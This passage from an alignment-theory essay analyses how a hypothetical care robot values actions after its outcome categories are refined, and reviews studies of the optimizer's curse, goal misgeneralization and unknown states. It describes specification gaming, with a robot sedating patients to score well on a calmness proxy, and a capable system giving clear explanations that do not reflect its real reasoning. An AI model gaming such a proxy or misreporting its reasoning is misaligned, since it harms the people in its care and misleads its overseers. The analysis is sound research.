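A robot that chose among these three doses at random would overestimate the value of its action by 0.34 on average, while one that chooses the highest-scoring dose overestimates it by 0.72. The robot would also do worse with all three doses available than with only the lower two, because the extra option lets it sedate more people. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a proxy increases with some of the attributes people value and omits the rest, as the robot's score omits being awake. An agent that keeps raising the proxy until it settles on a final state will have driven every omitted attribute to its minimum.

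Errors unrelated to the score can also mislead an agent. Suppose several drugs are each worth 0.45, slightly less than calling the nurse. Each drug's lifted value is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the others. The errors average zero, but with one drug available, the robot wrongly prefers it to the nurse half the time. With ten, at least one will appear to be worth 0.55 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, and the robot will choose a drug over the nurse.

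Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it in randomised trials, where the measured result of the best-scoring treatment tends to overstate its future performance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to systems that generate several candidate changes and keep the one with the highest measured gain. The overstatement is larger when more of the variation in the scores is noise. It can occur even with a single candidate if the system adopts only changes that appear to help. For example, if a change does harm of size e and is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is also e, the error averages zero overall but about 1.53e in the cases where the system adopts the change.

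Therefore, even if the equal split is right on average, that doesn't justify maximum entropy, because the robot acts on the cases where the split most overestimates an action's value.

### What would correct each method

The pulled-back utility's characteristic failure is to give full credit for any way of producing the old state. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes the same failure using transparency as an example. When designers train an AI system to value transparency, they may mean that it should explain its reasoning clearly. A more capable system can produce clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, and the original encoding of "transparent" doesn't distinguish these from faithful ones. Spizzirri's remedy is to keep revising the specification, which would let designers score the two kinds of explanation differently.

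The pulled-back utility is harmless if the designer meant to value every member of the cell equally, or if no available action produces the unwanted members. Otherwise the robot needs to know both the value of sedation and the share of patients each action sedates. If it learns only the value, it still needs a way to divide the calm cell, which the other methods provide.

Maximum entropy goes wrong by treating every action as if it produced the same mix. Its answer also depends on the list of states, so the robot in the first table switches from the medicine to the nurse once it distinguishes two kinds of sedation. The method does no harm when the actions have similar effects within the cell and equal shares are about right. Records can correct it, but only if they are separate for each action. If the hospital's pooled records accurately showed that half of all calm patients were sedated,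 the values would still be 0.36 and 0.54, as before.

A robot that uses maximin tends to prefer whichever option it has examined least. This failure is less obvious because calling the nurse looks like a sensible precaution. Calling the nurse scores well partly because nobody has refined "nurse attending". If the robot realises that the nurse may be attentive, which is worth 0.5, or overworked, which is worth 0.1, the lower expected utility of calling the nurse drops to 0.1. The robot then gives the medicine, which now has the highest score at 0.18. Preferring the least examined option does little harm if that option is a good one, and here the robot loses only 0.1 by calling the nurse. To correct the method, the robot needs a lower limit on how often talking works well. If it knew that at least 80% of the patients it calms by talking are content, talking would be worth at least 0.504, and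 it would talk.

Under least commitment, the robot has no false belief to correct, but it can't yet choose an action. Two rough bounds would be enough for it to choose. If at least 80% of patients calmed by talking are content, and at most 40% of those calmed by the medicine are, then talking is worth at least 0.504 and the medicine at most 0.468, so talking is the best action under every remaining distribution. If the robot can't get such bounds, it needs another rule for choosing, and it then has that rule's failures too. Armstrong's proposal to make an agent more cautious when its interpretations disagree has the same limitation, since the agent still needs a safe action or someone to ask.

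Whether the robot investigates before acting depends on the method. Suppose it can give up k units of utility to get records that show exactly how each action affects calm patients.

- With the pulled-back utility, it would pay nothing, because it values content and sedated patients equally.
- With maximum entropy, it would also pay nothing. It treats patients as independent, so it is already almost certain that the records will show an even split.
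- With maximin, it would again pay nothing. In the worst case every action sedates, the nurse is still the best choice, and the robot has wasted k.
- With minimax regret, it would pay up to 0.40. Once it has the records it can choose the best action, so its regret is exactly k, compared with 0.40 for calling the nurse. If it assumes a common mix, the limit is 0.32, which is the medicine's largest regret.
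- With least commitment, it has no answer for any cost between 0 and 0.40, because the records would be worth the price under some distributions and not under others.

The records would save 0.42 for a robot that was about to give the medicine. So the robots using the pulled-back utility or maximum entropy have the most to gain from the records, but they are among those that would give up nothing for them.

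This is an advantage of minimax regret, but only if the robot can find out. Without the records, the rule selects the nurse or the medicine, depending on the assumed mix.

### Learning from rewards on the finer states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, so it can sometimes correct its values after a refinement. Several recent experiments refine the agent's states while it learns. Guan and colleagues started with large groups of positions in a maze. Their algorithm splits a group when the best action for some part of it seems better than the best action for the whole group by more than a set threshold. The new groups start with the old group's values, much like pulled-back utilities, and the agent then adjusts them as it observes rewards. In one maze with 1,024 positions, the algorithm ended up with 232 groups.

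The threshold depends on a penalty for having more groups. In a maze of 256 positions with two narrow shortcuts, the agent ignored the shortcuts when a high penalty produced 34 groups, but used them when a lower penalty produced 55. In another test, the researchers moved the goal to the opposite corner, so the old values were no longer useful. They reset the values but kept the learned groups, and the agent learned the new task much faster than before, although some areas near the old goal stayed more finely divided than necessary.

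Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava (2025), in *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, instead split groups where the agent's prediction errors vary widely and, later in training, where its value estimates do. Their algorithm starts with prediction errors because early value estimates are unreliable. Over 50 runs on each of four simulated tasks, including delivering coffee in an office and scoring goals in football, it learned better policies than two existing methods. The comparison may somewhat overstate its advantage, because Nayyar and colleagues removed the hand-crafted starting weights that the other methods normally use.

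Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested what happens when a distinction rarely matters during training. A simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze, so "reach the corner" and "reach the cheese" are almost the same goal. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most about 1% of the reward, and ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change.

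In the experiments, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The researchers also tried methods that select mazes where the mouse's regret is high, which are mostly those where the two goals conflict. These methods led the mouse to the cheese even when only 1% of the original mazes had it outside the corner. They were less reliable on a harder task with keys and chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the available reward were wrong. Maximising the worst-case reward can also fail if some mazes offer little reward whatever the mouse does, just as maximin failed when the worst case was an illness that no act could prevent.

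Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that exact minimax regret avoids the problem, but their basic theorem assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy has no regret in any maze. The care robot has to act before it knows what its actions do, so it can't guarantee a regret below 0.40 unless it can investigate.

In all these experiments, the reward already reflects the distinction that matters. The mouse gets its reward from the cheese, so it can learn from experience that the corner is worth nothing without cheese. The care robot could learn the same way if someone scored each patient as content or sedated. But if its reward came from a sensor that detects only whether a patient is calm, it would receive the same reward for both, and it could not learn from practice that sedation is worth 0.2. The experiments are good evidence that agents can repair inherited values when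 they receive a reward on the finer states, but they don't test what to do when only the coarse reward is available.

### States that belonged to no cell

When an expansion adds a new state, the agent has even less information about that state's value, since there is no old value to inherit. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can reach states it didn't know existed. The agent learns over repeated episodes of fixed length, each starting from the same familiar state. When it reaches a new state, it gives that state the average value of the states it already knows, then corrects the value from experience.

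The average is meant to be optimistic because the algorithm explores by acting on upper estimates of value. If an estimate is too high, the agent tries the option and corrects the estimate, but if it is too low, the agent may never try the option. To make the average a safe upper estimate, Zhu and colleagues assume a "homeland condition": with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average of the known ones. They show that starting from any fixed fraction of the average could make the estimate too low. They also assume that every action in every state has at least some small probability of leading to each of the other states, so the agent will very probably have met every state within √T episodes.

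Under these assumptions, the agent's total loss compared with the best possible policy is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and we ignore logarithmic factors. The total grows only in proportion to √T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The last term is the cost of not knowing all the states in advance. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as comparable to the best bounds for agents that do know them. That is true of its growth with T, but the last term is no larger than the first only if A is at least H × S. With 10 steps and 4 states, the agent would need at least 40 actions. The paper contains proofs and no experiments.

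If the care robot discovers that patients may leave the ward, the rule could give that outcome a starting value of 0.5, the average of 1, 0 and 0.5. The rule would be a poor one for a refinement, because "sedated" would also start at 0.5, even though sedated patients had counted as calm. The average also depends on the list of states. If the robot had already split "distressed" into two states worth 0, the starting value would be 0.375.

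A poor starting value matters little to an agent that receives accurate rewards and can start again after every mistake, but the care robot may have neither advantage. The assumption that any state can follow any other rules out permanent harm, because it implies that a patient who has died has some chance of becoming calm again.
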